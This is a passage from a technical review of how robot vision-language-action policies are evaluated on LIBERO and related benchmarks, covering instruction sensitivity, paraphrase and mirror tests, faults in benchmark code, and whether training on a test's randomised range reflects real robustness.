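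Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, measured how much policies need the instruction by giving them the wrong one. They kept the scene and the success checker for one task but used the training instruction of another task in the same suite. If the policy still completes the original task, it didn't need the instruction. With $p_{\text{correct}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ as the success rates under the two instructions, they define

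$$\text{language share} = \frac{p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{correct}}}$$

On LIBERO-Spatial, the original OpenVLA succeeds in 85.6% of rollouts with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its language share, the fraction of its success lost when the instruction is wrong, is 97%. This is an upper limit on how much of its success requires an instruction, because a wrong instruction can also mislead a policy that could have succeeded without one.

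Whether a VLA ignores language depends on both the policy and the suite. OpenVLA's language share is at least 97% on all four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT's is 100% on LIBERO-Goal but only 2% on LIBERO-Object, where it fetches the right object 96% of the time even when the instruction names the wrong one. π0.5's is 27% on LIBERO-Spatial, 67% on LIBERO-Object, 100% on LIBERO-Goal and 39% on LIBERO-Long.

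All three policies scored zero on LIBERO-Goal when given the wrong instruction. This result fits the entropy argument better than Fei and colleagues' blank-instruction results do, perhaps because the policies received a familiar sentence instead of no text.

### Why rewording hurts some policies more than others

Li, Tan and colleagues also tested each policy with reworded instructions, keeping the starting states the same. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA's success fell from 85.6% to 47.6%, a loss of 38 points with a 95% interval from 31 to 45. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points and π0.5 lost 7.2, and neither had a clear loss on any other suite.

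The language share helps explain this difference. If a reworded instruction misleads a policy no more than another task's instruction does, it can lower the policy's score by at most $p_{\text{correct}} - p_{\text{wrong}}$. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, that is only about two points, so its score there would stay steady whether it understood every rewording or none.

Needing the instruction less is only part of the explanation, because the newer policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, also cope with most rewordings. On LIBERO-Goal, where all three policies depend completely on the instruction, rewording it removes about 48% of OpenVLA's success but only 10% of OpenVLA-OFT's and 7% of π0.5's. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 relies on the instruction for up to 67% of its success, and rewording didn't lower its score at all. A high score after a nuisance change is decent evidence of robustness here, because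 a separate test had already shown that the policy responds to the input.

OpenVLA was trained on ten instruction strings per suite, and it seems to depend on their exact form. Its score fell by 14.8 points when individual words were replaced, by 28.8 with typing errors and changes of capitalisation, and by 48.0 with new sentence structures. The drop was generally smaller when the new wording was closer to the original. OpenVLA-OFT showed this pattern only weakly and π0.5 not at all. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT have the same underlying network and learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone don't determine how a policy uses language. But OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist images and the robot's joint readings, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it more robust.

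Li, Tan and colleagues had the model generate an action for each of three rewordings of the instruction and used the most central action. OpenVLA's success rate was 53.2%, far below the 85.6% it reached with the training instruction, so the loss isn't random noise that averaging would remove.

Even a capable policy's success can depend on a single noun in the instruction. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turns on a LIBERO stove 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Li, Tan and colleagues kept all references to objects in their rewordings, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT lost only 10.4 points. They note that the same policy loses about 33 points on the same suite in another benchmark, LIBERO-Para, mostly because that benchmark changes the words for objects.

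A nuisance change must also leave the task itself unchanged. In Li, Tan and colleagues' study, one language model wrote the rewordings and another approved them, but one of the researchers checked 240 and judged that 78 changed the task. Leaving those out didn't change the estimated losses much, so the main result holds. Such a high error rate is still a concern for automatically generated tests, because a policy might follow a faulty rewording correctly and be scored as failing.

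### Weak generalisation or a shortcut?

Jiang and colleagues object that when a policy's score drops under conditions outside its training data, the cause may be weak generalisation rather than exploitation of the benchmark. If a policy has only seen one camera position and fails when the camera is twice as far away, that failure doesn't show that it relied on a shortcut. Most of LIBERO-Plus is open to this objection, as are the swapped positions and new tasks in LIBERO-PRO.

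The objection matters most for claims about how a policy got its score. Under either explanation, a high LIBERO score doesn't show that a robot follows instructions. But a low score on altered scenes doesn't by itself show that researchers have tuned their policies to a benchmark, or that a policy would fail under conditions it was trained for.

Evaluators can answer the objection by testing only conditions that the training data covers, as Jiang and colleagues did when they moved CALVIN's blocks only within the range used in training. The wrong-instruction test on LIBERO-Goal also meets this condition, because the scene and all ten instructions appear together in training. Its result is partly reassuring, because every policy stopped doing the original task when the instruction changed.

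A benchmark can also state how far each test departs from the training data. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces LIBERO-Gen, which has separate levels for conditions like those in training, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains. The best policy tested, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations. A failure on new combinations is better evidence of how a policy combines what it has learned than a failure on something entirely new.

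ManipScope (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also checks several other explanations for a failure. Its 48 new scenes use RoboTwin 2.0's objects and skills, and it tests policies trained on the ordinary RoboTwin demonstrations. In the main diagnostic test, the evaluator picks a starting state with $k$ possible targets and runs the policy from it once for each target, changing only the instruction. The policy passes that state only if the first object it moves is the correct one in all $k$ runs.

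If a policy chose a target at random in each run, it would pass a state with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^k$$

or 25% for two targets and 3.7% for three. If it always chose the same object, it would never pass, although it would still be right under one of the $k$ instructions.

Random choice would pass 16% of states across the ten scenes in this test. The ten policies that Li, Li and colleagues count in their combined result passed 39 of 1,000, or 3.9%. They did worse than chance because in 68% of states they moved the same object under every instruction. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 passed 44 of 50 states, so the instructions were clear enough to follow. But the agent looks at images and controls the robot through tools, which is a very different interface from the policies', so this isn't a fair comparison of skill.

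A policy with a fixed preference can score high or low on an ordinary test, depending on which object the instruction names. The policies succeeded in 77.0% of rollouts in a scene where the instruction was to take the smaller block, which they tended to prefer anyway. They succeeded in 1.2% in another scene, where the instruction was to take the block on the plate.

Missing motor skills don't explain these failures. Nine of the ten policies succeeded in at least 70% of rollouts on nine or more of the ten related training tasks. Li, Li and colleagues also had an agent choose the object and let one of the policies, DM0.5, carry out the movement. In three scenes with ten states each, DM0.5 had passed none of the states alone, but with the agent it passed seven, six and three.

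Five of six policies also failed on unmodified RoboTwin training tasks, so the new scenes don't explain the failures either. When told to pick up the blue block, these five never moved it first in 100 rollouts altogether. They tended to start with the block that the demonstrations handle first. The sixth policy, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 rollouts.

This answers much of the objection, but the instruction was still new. Each of RoboTwin's block tasks has a single goal, so its demonstrations never require a policy to use the wording to choose between blocks. The policies had little chance to learn to do this, and their failure shows a gap in the data as much as a flaw in the models. It also shows that a high score on those tasks is not evidence that a policy can choose the right object from an instruction.

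The same paper reports a related test on LIBERO-Object, where two policies followed a changed instruction in 99% to 100% of runs when the change switched the target between two positions that had held targets in training. For other positions, one policy succeeded in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none. Both could follow an instruction only within the combinations that training had covered, like Emukpere and colleagues' policy, which failed when an object stood in an unfamiliar region.

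### Mirrors and the need for a control

A nuisance change can have side effects that lower the score without exposing a shortcut. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, added mirrors to eight RoboDojo tasks without changing the instructions, the objects' starting positions or the success rules. A reflected object looks like the real one but isn't where it appears to be, so the test shows whether a policy can distinguish an object's appearance from its location.

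Adding mirrors lowered the success rates of all five policies tested, by between 10.8 and 56.7 percentage points when averaged over three mirror arrangements. An agent using GPT-6 Astra had the smallest average drop, succeeding 65.0% of the time without mirrors, 62.5% with one mirror and 47.5% on a mirrored table. Rex-M1 Preview's success rate fell from 66.7% without mirrors to 4.2% on the mirrored table.

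An upright mirror also gets in the robot's way. To separate this from the effect of the reflection, the researchers replaced the mirrors with plain panels of the same shape and tested two policies, WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5, on 120 matched pairs of rollouts each. With two mirrors, WALL-OSS failed with the mirrors but not the panels in 25 pairs, and with the panels but not the mirrors in 2. For Awomo-0.5, the counts were 42 and 3. With one mirror, the counts were much closer, at 9 and 4 for WALL-OSS and 16 and 7 for Awomo-0.5.

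These counts show how much of each drop comes from the reflection. With one mirror, WALL-OSS's success fell from 67.5% to 21.7%. The pairs where it succeeded only with the plain panel outnumbered those where it succeeded only with the mirror by just five, so its success with the panel must have been about 26%. The panel alone accounts for nearly all of the drop. With two mirrors, Awomo-0.5's success fell from 60.8% to 6.7%. The same calculation gives about 39% with plain panels, so the reflections account for more than half of the drop.

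The control therefore supports the claim that reflections have a real effect, but in some cases the effect is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Contact with the panel doesn't explain all the remaining failures, because the robot touched neither the mirror nor the panel in at least half of the cases where only the mirror caused a failure. Jiang and colleagues' objection still applies, because these policies probably saw few mirrors in training. The test is useful for anyone putting a robot in a room with reflective surfaces, but it isn't evidence that the policies exploit RoboDojo.

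### What one average hides

An average over many changes depends on how many of each kind the benchmark includes. If a fraction $w$ of the rollouts have nuisance changes, the average score is

$$\bar{S} = w\,S_{\text{nuisance}} + (1-w)\,S_{\text{counterfactual}}$$

In Chen and colleagues' results, π0.5 averages about 91% on nuisance changes and 26% on counterfactual ones. It would score 59% on a test split evenly between the two. If nine-tenths of the changes were nuisance changes, it would score 85% and rank above a policy that succeeds 80% of the time on both kinds.

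LIBERO-Plus has a similar problem because most of its seven changes leave the correct action the same. *StellaVLA* (2026) introduces a policy that averages 85.1% on it, compared with 75.0% for the earlier StarVLA-OFT. The new policy does much better with moved cameras, altered starting poses and image noise. Under layout changes, which include moved targets, the two score 79.3% and 79.2%. The ten-point gain in the average is therefore almost no evidence that the new policy is better at finding a target that has moved.

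Even language robustness can be too broad a category, because the same system can score differently on two tests of it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compares six systems whose scores differ by only 1.58 points on ordinary LIBERO but range from 51.16% to 82.24% on LIBERO-Para, which rewords the instructions. The systems averaged 84.34% on LIBERO-Plus's language changes and 70.87% on LIBERO-Para, and the gap between the two tests was about 9 to 19 points, depending on the system. Cosmos Policy ranked second in the benchmark's test of general robustness but fifth on reworded instructions.

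Averaging over rollouts can hide the failure even if every change is counterfactual, because a policy with a fixed preference succeeds whenever the instruction happens to match it. Li, Li and colleagues tested a policy called Motus with two instructions in each layout, one for a red object and one for a blue object. Motus succeeded in 40% of individual rollouts but followed both instructions in only one of 40 pairs, while π0.5 did so in 29. Counting a pair as a success only when the policy follows both instructions prevents a fixed preference from raising the score.

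## How can randomised tests give wrong scores?

An altered condition can expose a shortcut only if it sets the task the evaluator intended. For each condition, a generator has to produce a scene in which the task is possible, an instruction that describes the task, and a success checker that tests for it. People can inspect every condition on a list of 24, but nobody checks all of the thousands that a generator produces, and one faulty line of code can spoil most of them. A faulty condition often looks like a policy failure, because the rollout ends without success in either case.

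Suppose that a share $p$ of the conditions are impossible, a share $q$ already meet the success rule before the robot moves, and the policy succeeds at a rate $S$ on the rest. If the checker accepts success at any moment, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = (1 - p - q)\,S + q$$

A policy with $S = 80\%$ scores 60% if a quarter of the conditions are impossible, and 85% if a quarter are already complete.

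### The wrong instruction in LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO-PRO reported that models with success rates above 90% on LIBERO fell to 0.0% when the test conditions were changed. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the models had memorised movements and layouts instead of understanding the tasks. However, the benchmark's released code had a fault that could produce such zeros by itself.

LIBERO-PRO made new tasks by rewriting the goal and the instruction inside the text file that defines a LIBERO task, without changing the file's name. But the evaluation code took the instruction from the file name, so the policy received the old instruction while the checker scored the new goal. In one case that Chen, Zhou and colleagues found in their audit, the policy was told to turn on the stove but the checker required the stove to be off, so a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would fail.

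According to Chen and colleagues, the maintainers have acknowledged the fault in the project's public repository and recommend reading the instruction from inside the file. The fault affects only the two tests that change the instruction, the new tasks and the rewordings. The tests with new object appearances and swapped positions keep the original instruction. A fifth test changes the surroundings, but the public release lacks the files for it. Chen and colleagues left this test out, while Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, generated the missing files with the benchmark's own code.

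The table shows how correcting the instruction changed π0.5's success rate on new tasks, in percent. The middle two columns come from Chen, Zhou and colleagues. The last column comes from an independent re-evaluation posted in a discussion thread. Singh and Kanjilal report that re-evaluation but did not rerun it.

| Suite | Public leaderboard | Old instruction | Corrected instruction | Second corrected test |
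|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 53 |
| Object | 1 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 10 |
| Goal | 0 | 8.6 | 20.0 | 22 |
| Long | 1 | not reported | not reported | 18 |

Chen and colleagues' corrected scores are within about a point of these, so the size of the correction is well established. On LIBERO-Spatial, it raised π0.5's score by 52.8 percentage points. Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared π0.5 with three accelerated versions of it, and the correction moved π0.5 from joint last to first among the four. This change in rank means little because the gaps are so small. If each score comes from 500 rollouts, as the steps of 0.2 points suggest, first and last place were one success apart before the correction and five apart after it.

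Much of the headline result still holds, because the wrong instruction doesn't affect the tests that swap positions. In those tests, OpenVLA and π0 score 0% on all four suites on the leaderboard, and π0.5 scores between 8% and 38%. Its 20% on LIBERO-Spatial looks too low, since Chen and colleagues measured about 46%, as did Chen, Zhou and colleagues. The wrong instruction can't explain that difference. But the claim that π0.5 almost never carries out a new task is wrong, because it does so about half the time on LIBERO-Spatial.

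The fault can also raise a policy's score. In the rewording test, the policy received the familiar instruction instead of a reworded one, so the test was the same as the ordinary one. The leaderboard lists OpenVLA at 97% on reworded LIBERO-Spatial instructions, but Li, Tan and colleagues measured 47.6% with their own rewordings. The fault would explain much of this gap, though the two tests used different wordings. Correcting the fault barely changed π0.5's rewording score.

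Errors in the leaderboard also affect later papers that compare their policies with it. Singh and Kanjilal's policy averages 52% on new tasks, compared with 1% for π0.5 on the leaderboard. Against π0.5's corrected score of 26%, their policy is about twice as good on average but slightly worse on two of the four suites. They point this out, and add that they can't tell which instructions produced each leaderboard entry. With the old instructions, π0.5 scored 54% over all the tests in the re-evaluation, close to the leaderboard's 53%, which suggests that its leaderboard entry has the fault.

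### Did the nonsense instructions reach the policy?

Zhou and colleagues also replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx". The policy moved almost exactly as before and picked up the dressing, which they took as evidence that the instruction has little effect on its decisions. But if they put the nonsense in the task file and ran the code they later released, the policy would have received the normal instruction, which would explain its normal behaviour. It's unclear whether this happened, because the paper doesn't say how the text was delivered and the later audits don't examine this experiment.

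Other experiments show what policies do when they do receive nonsense instructions. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on LIBERO-Goal, replacing the normal instruction with an empty one, "do something" or "xxx". They used the same 200 starting states each time, each taken from the stored file of one particular task. π0.5 completed the task its starting state came from in 96.0% of rollouts with the normal instruction and in 10.5% with "xxx". But in 86.5% of the "xxx" rollouts it still completed one of the scene's ten tasks, most often putting the bowl on the plate. The other five policies completed the original task in at most 5.5% of rollouts with "xxx".

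On LIBERO-Goal, nonsense text changes what the policy does, so unchanged behaviour would suggest that the text had not reached the policy. But the salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT, for one, hardly needs the instruction. The behaviour Zhou and colleagues saw is therefore plausible even if the text did reach the policy. Their observation still adds little to the better-documented tests, because it is a single example without counts and it is uncertain whether the text was delivered.

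Jang and colleagues also cite a study by Grant and colleagues that makes one LIBERO-Plus result harder to believe. Fei and colleagues reported that OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Goal did not drop markedly when the instruction was blank. Grant and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task at most 12% of the time when given an empty string. If the blank instruction never reached the policy in Fei and colleagues' test, that would explain their result, but nobody has shown that this happened.

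### Extra text in the LIBERO-Plus instructions

LIBERO-Plus took its instructions from file names too, which include the settings of each change. As a result, 8,493 of its 10,030 variants have extra text at the end of their instructions, according to *La-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a family of small robot policies. In one variant with a moved camera, the instruction to put the soup in the basket ends with "view 0 0 100 2 4 initstate 0". Chen, Zhou and colleagues found another fault in the task files themselves, where some instructions begin with text meant for the language model that rewrote them.

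A test of camera position therefore also tests how a policy handles strange wording, which lowers some policies' scores far more than others'. *La-JEPA* reports that removing the extra text raised scores by 19.3 points for Fast-WAM, 8.1 for LeapBot-WA and 4.1 for Cosmos Policy, all built on video generators. Scores for policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points overall.

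The effect can be larger for a single kind of change. On LIBERO-Object with moved cameras, Chen, Zhou and colleagues' correction raised π0.5's score from 84.3% to 92.4% but raised that of its accelerated version, ProbeFlow, only from 90.2% to 92.2%, which erased ProbeFlow's apparent lead of almost six points. OpenVLA may have lost even more, because it depends heavily on the exact form of its instructions. If Fei and colleagues used the same evaluation code, some of OpenVLA's collapse under new cameras and lighting could be a reaction to the instruction text.

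Reading the instruction from inside the task file repairs LIBERO-PRO but doesn't fully repair LIBERO-Plus. For most LIBERO-Plus variants, the file contains a reworded instruction, so a lighting test would still change the language too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues nevertheless recommend this repair. *ELMO* (2026), a paper on imitation learning, instead restores the training instruction for every variant except those meant to test rewording. This seems better because each test then changes only one thing. *GenPA* (2026), which builds policies from image generators, runs the benchmark with both the released and the cleaned instructions, so readers can compare its scores with older ones.

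### Tasks that are impossible or already complete

Even with the right instruction, the scene can make the task impossible. In one of LIBERO-PRO's tests with new surroundings, the program saved new starting states in one folder but loaded old ones from another. So when it replaced a living-room table with a kitchen, the objects started at their old positions in mid-air, fell and bounced off the table. In RoboDojo's Organize Table task, the robot had to put the remaining objects in a drawer, but the scene contained none.

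The opposite fault occurred in a RoboCasa task where the robot moves drinkware from one counter to another. The scene generator could choose the same counter as the start and the destination, in which case the rollout counted as a success before the robot moved. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues redrew these scenes, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to 0%. Its original score probably came entirely from scenes where the task was already complete at the start.

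An evaluator can also create impossible conditions by widening a range too far. LIBERO-PRO includes tests that move the target object in LIBERO-Object by 7 to 35 centimetres along one of two directions. Singh and Kanjilal found that a 35-centimetre shift in one direction put the object out of the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. In the other direction, it moved the basket off the table in four tasks, and a fifth task could not be loaded. They therefore counted half of the 200 rollouts at each of these settings as impossible, although Zhou and colleagues had designed LIBERO-PRO to keep every altered task physically possible.

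For the first direction, Singh and Kanjilal's policy succeeded in 44.5% of all rollouts and in 83% of those they considered possible. These figures correspond to 89 and 83 successes, so the policy must have succeeded in six rollouts they had counted as impossible. They treated any object more than 85.5 centimetres from the robot's base as out of reach, which seems slightly too strict.

Impossible conditions don't explain π0.5's failures in these tests. It scored zero at 35 centimetres even after the exclusions. With a shift of 28 centimetres in the first direction, every rollout was possible, and π0.5 succeeded in 10.5% of them, compared with 86.5% for Singh and Kanjilal's policy. Their policy had trained on widely varied layouts and π0.5 had not, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of training data than about the two designs.

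Sometimes a mismatch between the instruction and the checker is part of the benchmark's design. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, one of which makes the instruction ambiguous but keeps the original goal and checker. If the ambiguous instruction has two reasonable interpretations, a policy that follows the unintended one fails. This test can show how often a policy guesses the intended task, but a failure doesn't show that the policy misunderstood the instruction.

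### When the same seed gives different conditions

A seed lets an evaluator use the same random draws for every policy only if it controls every random choice and the program applies the draws to the same range each time. Chen, Zhou and colleagues found benchmarks that violated each condition.

RoboTwin scatters clutter within limits that the program stores at the start. Each episode changed the stored limits instead of a copy, so the changes accumulated. Suppose a seed selects the midpoint of a range from 0 to 10 centimetres, which places an object at 5 centimetres. If earlier episodes have moved the range to 4 to 14 centimetres, the same seed places the object at 9. The clutter therefore depended on how many episodes the program had already run, and an evaluator who split a test across several machines would get different scenes from one who ran it on a single machine.

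In RoboCasa, too, scenes could depend on what had run before, so two runs with the same starting seed could generate different scenes for the same trial number. Reloading a saved scene didn't always fix this. In some tasks, the robot and objects returned to their saved positions, but the checker used target positions from a newly generated scene and could score a saved success as a failure.

Other random choices didn't depend on the seed at all. RoboTwin could pair the same scene with a different instruction, and VLABench didn't pass the seed to the code that generates scenes. If the evaluator asked for a task order other than the default, LIBERO-Plus chose that order before setting the seed.

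These faults don't necessarily bias a score. If two policies get different random scenes from the same range, the differences between scenes add noise that averages out over enough rollouts. The accumulating clutter limits are worse because more rollouts move the range itself further from the one the benchmark describes.

Software versions can have an even larger effect. LIBERO didn't specify which version of its physics engine, MuJoCo, to use, and different versions produce different camera images. On one bowl task, π0.5 succeeded in 62% of rollouts with version 3.8.1 and 88% with version 3.3.2. Changing the random seed would not have revealed this, because the difference comes from how MuJoCo renders the scene.

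### Averages that depend on the mix

A benchmark's average score depends on its mix of changes, even when it sets up every test condition correctly. OpenVLA scores 52% overall on the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, although it scores zero on every test with swapped positions or new tasks. The other three kinds of test, which make up 60% of the total, leave the correct action unchanged.

The leaderboard's totals don't cover the same tests. OpenVLA's total includes the tests with new surroundings, but the total for another policy, X-VLA, does not. OpenVLA leads X-VLA by 52% to 46% on the published totals, but only by about 48% to 46% when the scores are averaged over the tests both policies took.

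LIBERO-MOR weights every kind of disturbance equally, so the ten that affect the camera images count five times as much as the two that affect the surroundings. Chen, Li and colleagues divide each policy's success rate under disturbance by its success rate without disturbance. Across seven policies, this ratio averages 55.4% for image disturbances, 73.8% for surroundings and 57.8% overall. Weighting the benchmark's five groups of disturbances equally would raise the overall average only modestly, to about 60%. The weighting matters more for UniVLA, whose ratio is 39.5% for image disturbances but 50.2% overall.

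A score can depend more on the mix of disturbance strengths than on the mix of disturbance kinds. Under mild motion blur, π0.5 keeps 67.0% of its normal success, and under the strongest blur it keeps 0.5%. LIBERO-MOR gives mild, medium and strong settings equal weight, but a real camera might rarely produce the strongest blur. To predict success in a particular place, a reader would have to weight the separate results by how often each setting occurs there, which can't be done from the average alone.

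### Checks and what they miss

One check is to run a scripted solver, as Chen and colleagues did on the new LIBERO-Object tasks. Their program had exact object positions and succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts. Even if all ten failures came from impossible conditions, excluding those conditions would raise π0.5's score only from 11.0% to about 12%. The solver would also have exposed the fault in LIBERO-PRO's original code, because it took the object's name from the delivered instruction and so would have fetched the old object and failed. A solver that read the goal from the task file would have succeeded and missed the fault.

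A solver can also succeed when another object hides the target from the cameras. When it fails, the task may be impossible or the script may be poor.

Evaluators can use replay instead of writing a solver. They restore a saved starting state, replay the actions from a successful rollout and check that the task succeeds again. This can catch RoboCasa's wrong target positions and some changes in the physics. It can't detect a wrong instruction, because the recorded actions don't depend on the text. It also needs a successful rollout for each condition. Singh and Kanjilal got these for their training data by adapting human demonstrations to each new layout, running them in the simulator and keeping those that succeeded. Using the same filter to build a test would remove layouts that are solvable but hard for the adapted demonstrations, making the test easier.

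An evaluator can check the starting state without a demonstration. The evaluator lets the objects settle, then confirms that they are where the task description puts them, that the arm can reach them and that the goal isn't already met. Jang and colleagues let the objects settle for ten steps and found that none of the ten tasks' goals was already met. Such a check would have caught the falling objects in LIBERO-PRO and the shared counter in RoboCasa. However, simple rules for reach can reject objects the arm can reach or accept ones it can't. Singh and Kanjilal's rule excluded six rollouts in which their policy succeeded, and a distance limit would accept an object that is close enough but behind an obstacle.

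The easiest check is to record the exact text that the policy receives and read some of it. *MiniWAM* (2026), another paper on compact policies, stores the released instruction, the cleaned one and the original training instruction for each LIBERO-Plus variant. It also checks that the stored numerical encoding of the text matches a freshly computed one, to catch errors introduced after the text leaves the file. Anyone reading the text would have found the faults in both LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus within minutes. To find a mismatch between the text and the checker, such as RoboTwin's unstated rule about which way a shoe must point, the reader would also have to compare the two.

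Counting completed rollouts does not replace any of these checks. Chen, Li and colleagues report zero invalid episodes among 13,400 per policy, but they mean that every planned rollout ran to its end. A rollout of an impossible task also runs to its end, and the benchmark records it as an ordinary failure.

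## Can a policy be trained to pass the randomised test as well?

Once a benchmark's maintainers publish the range of its test conditions, developers can generate training data across the same range. If the randomised score then rises, the policy may have gained the robustness the test is supposed to measure, so that it can now find a bowl wherever the bowl stands. Or it may have fitted a range wider than before but still known in advance, and will fail when something else changes.

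Both readings predict the same success rate inside the range, so the distinction hardly matters for a robot that will only work there. People who use the score to predict how a robot will perform in new kitchens or with new objects or cameras need to know which reading is correct, and the best evidence comes from testing the robot with changes that the training data left out.

### When training covers the whole test

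In recent RoboTwin 2.0 papers, developers train a single policy on all 50 tasks, using 50 clean and 500 randomised demonstrations per task, then test it in both kinds of scene. In the results that Jiang and colleagues collected, the best policy scores 95.8% in clean scenes and 96.1% in randomised ones. Their small probe scores 60.4% and 59.4%. With 5,000 rollouts in each setting, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

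Ten of every eleven training demonstrations came from randomised scenes, so we should expect the near-equal scores. We would learn more about robustness from the same comparison if the policies had seen only clean scenes in training. The randomised test still separates strong policies from weak ones, since the best leads the probe by almost 37 points, but that lead reflects how well each policy learned the tasks more than how well it handles unfamiliar conditions.

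RoboTwin's readers know what the policies were trained on, but SimplerEnv doesn't restrict training data. A developer can therefore train a policy on data from the test simulator, instead of using the usual real-robot data and training the policy to generalise to simulation. Jiang and colleagues did this with the small networks that passed the WidowX test. Each network had 22 million parameters and learned one task from 120 scripted demonstrations recorded in the simulator, five for each of the 24 official starting states. The script shifted the objects by only about 2.5 millimetres and turned them by up to 15 degrees. The networks' combined score was 94.8%, compared with 95.8% for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining on real and simulated data.

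The researchers adjusted their script to show that such a high-scoring policy exists, so 94.8% is not a fair estimate of how well the method works. The result also doesn't suggest that X-VLA got its score the same way, but a reader who sees only a SimplerEnv score can't tell which of the two routes produced it. Drawing the starting states from a wide range would probably stop these demonstrations from working, though a developer with access to the simulator could record new ones across that range.

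### Training on LIBERO-Plus's changes

Fei and colleagues did something similar openly. They used their automated LIBERO-Plus pipeline to produce more than 20,000 successful trajectories in altered scenes. They then used these trajectories to further train a version of OpenVLA-OFT that had already learned all four LIBERO suites. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus in percent.

| Change | Before | After |
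|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Light | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All variants | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Roughly half of the overall gain came from better performance under camera changes. The success rate there rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, which suggests that the earlier failures came largely from missing training data, as one would expect from Jiang and colleagues' objection to such tests. Success with new starting poses of the arm improved far less, possibly because a recorded movement stays correct when the camera moves, but a new starting pose requires a different movement.

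Fei and colleagues describe the result as greater robustness to unseen variations. The same pipeline produced the training set and the test, so the variations may be unseen only in the sense that they are new draws from a familiar range. The comparison also lacks a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary LIBERO scenes, so we don't know how much of the smaller gains came from additional training alone.

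### Moving every object in the training scenes

Singh and Kanjilal built RageVLA, a system with 0.21 billion parameters, around training data in which almost nothing stays where LIBERO put it. Their program cuts each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping and placing, and links each phase to the object it acts on. It then rearranges the objects and fixtures on the table and moves the gripper's path along with them:

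$$\tilde{T}_{e,t} = \tilde{T}_o\, T_o^{-1}\, T_{e,t}$$

Here $T_{e,t}$ is the gripper's position and orientation at time $t$ in the original demonstration, $T_o$ is the object's original position and orientation, and the tilde marks the new ones. The product $T_o^{-1} T_{e,t}$ gives the gripper's position and orientation relative to the object. The equation keeps these fixed, so if the program turns a box by 90 degrees, the grasp turns with it.

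In about 70% of attempts, the program scatters objects and fixtures uniformly over the usable space, and in the rest it moves them less. It also transfers tasks to LIBERO's other rooms and table surfaces. A language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. The 50 human demonstrations of each of LIBERO's 130 tasks became 132,610 training trajectories. Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts or instructions from LIBERO-PRO, but they point out that uniform placement can produce its swapped layouts. They did not vary the objects' colours or textures.

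The policy's design also encourages it to use object positions. One part, trained with labels from the simulator, lists where the objects are in the main camera image. A small network then turns this list, along with compact encodings of both camera images and the instruction, into movements.

The next table shows the LIBERO-PRO scores of RageVLA and π0.5, in percent, averaged over the four suites. The π0.5 scores on swapped positions and new tasks come from the independent re-evaluation with corrected instructions, and its other scores come from the public leaderboard.

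| LIBERO-PRO test | Varied in RageVLA's training? | RageVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New object appearance | no | 72 | 96 |
| Reworded instruction | yes | 93 | 96 |
| Swapped positions | yes | 59 | 27 |
| New task | indirectly | 52 | 26 |
| New surroundings | yes | 86 | 53 |

Singh and Kanjilal report a total of 72% for RageVLA against 53% for π0.5. With the corrected scores, π0.5 averages about 60%, so RageVLA's lead shrinks from 19 points to about 12.

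RageVLA does much better where its training data varied the layout or surroundings, but much worse than π0.5 on new appearances, the one kind of change its training data left out. On LIBERO-Long with new appearances, it succeeds in only 45% of rollouts. We would expect this pattern from a policy that has fitted a wider range of conditions. However, π0.5 also has far broader visual pretraining, which may help it when an object looks different. Singh and Kanjilal, of the company Ragento, trained RageVLA only once and did not test the new data and the new design separately, so we can't say which produced the gains.

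RageVLA was also tested to see whether it acts on the positions it perceives, since a policy with so much training data might instead recall a memorised path that happens to fit. In 200 LIBERO-Object rollouts, each object in the policy's list was given the next object's position, while the camera images stayed the same. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5% in LIBERO's original layouts, and from 96.5% to 3% in swapped ones. The policy followed the false positions even in scenes where a memorised movement would have worked, which is good evidence that the list guides the arm.

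By contrast, removing the list left success at 96.5% in the original layouts but reduced it to 69% in the swapped layouts. RageVLA can therefore pass the ordinary LIBERO-Object test without its list of positions, by relying on its other inputs or perhaps by repeating movements learned in training. Its score on that test doesn't show whether the list helps.

The results on displaced objects show that fitting the test's range and gaining a real ability can be the same thing. When the evaluator moved the target by 7, 14 and 21 centimetres in one direction, RageVLA succeeded in 98%, 88% and 90.5% of rollouts, while π0.5 fell from 91% to 59.5% and then 39.5%. RageVLA had trained with objects all over the reachable part of the table, so all three distances were within its training range. But a policy that has fitted every reachable position can find a familiar object at any of them, even if this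 ability doesn't extend to an unfamiliar-looking object.

### The same instruction in scenes that need different actions

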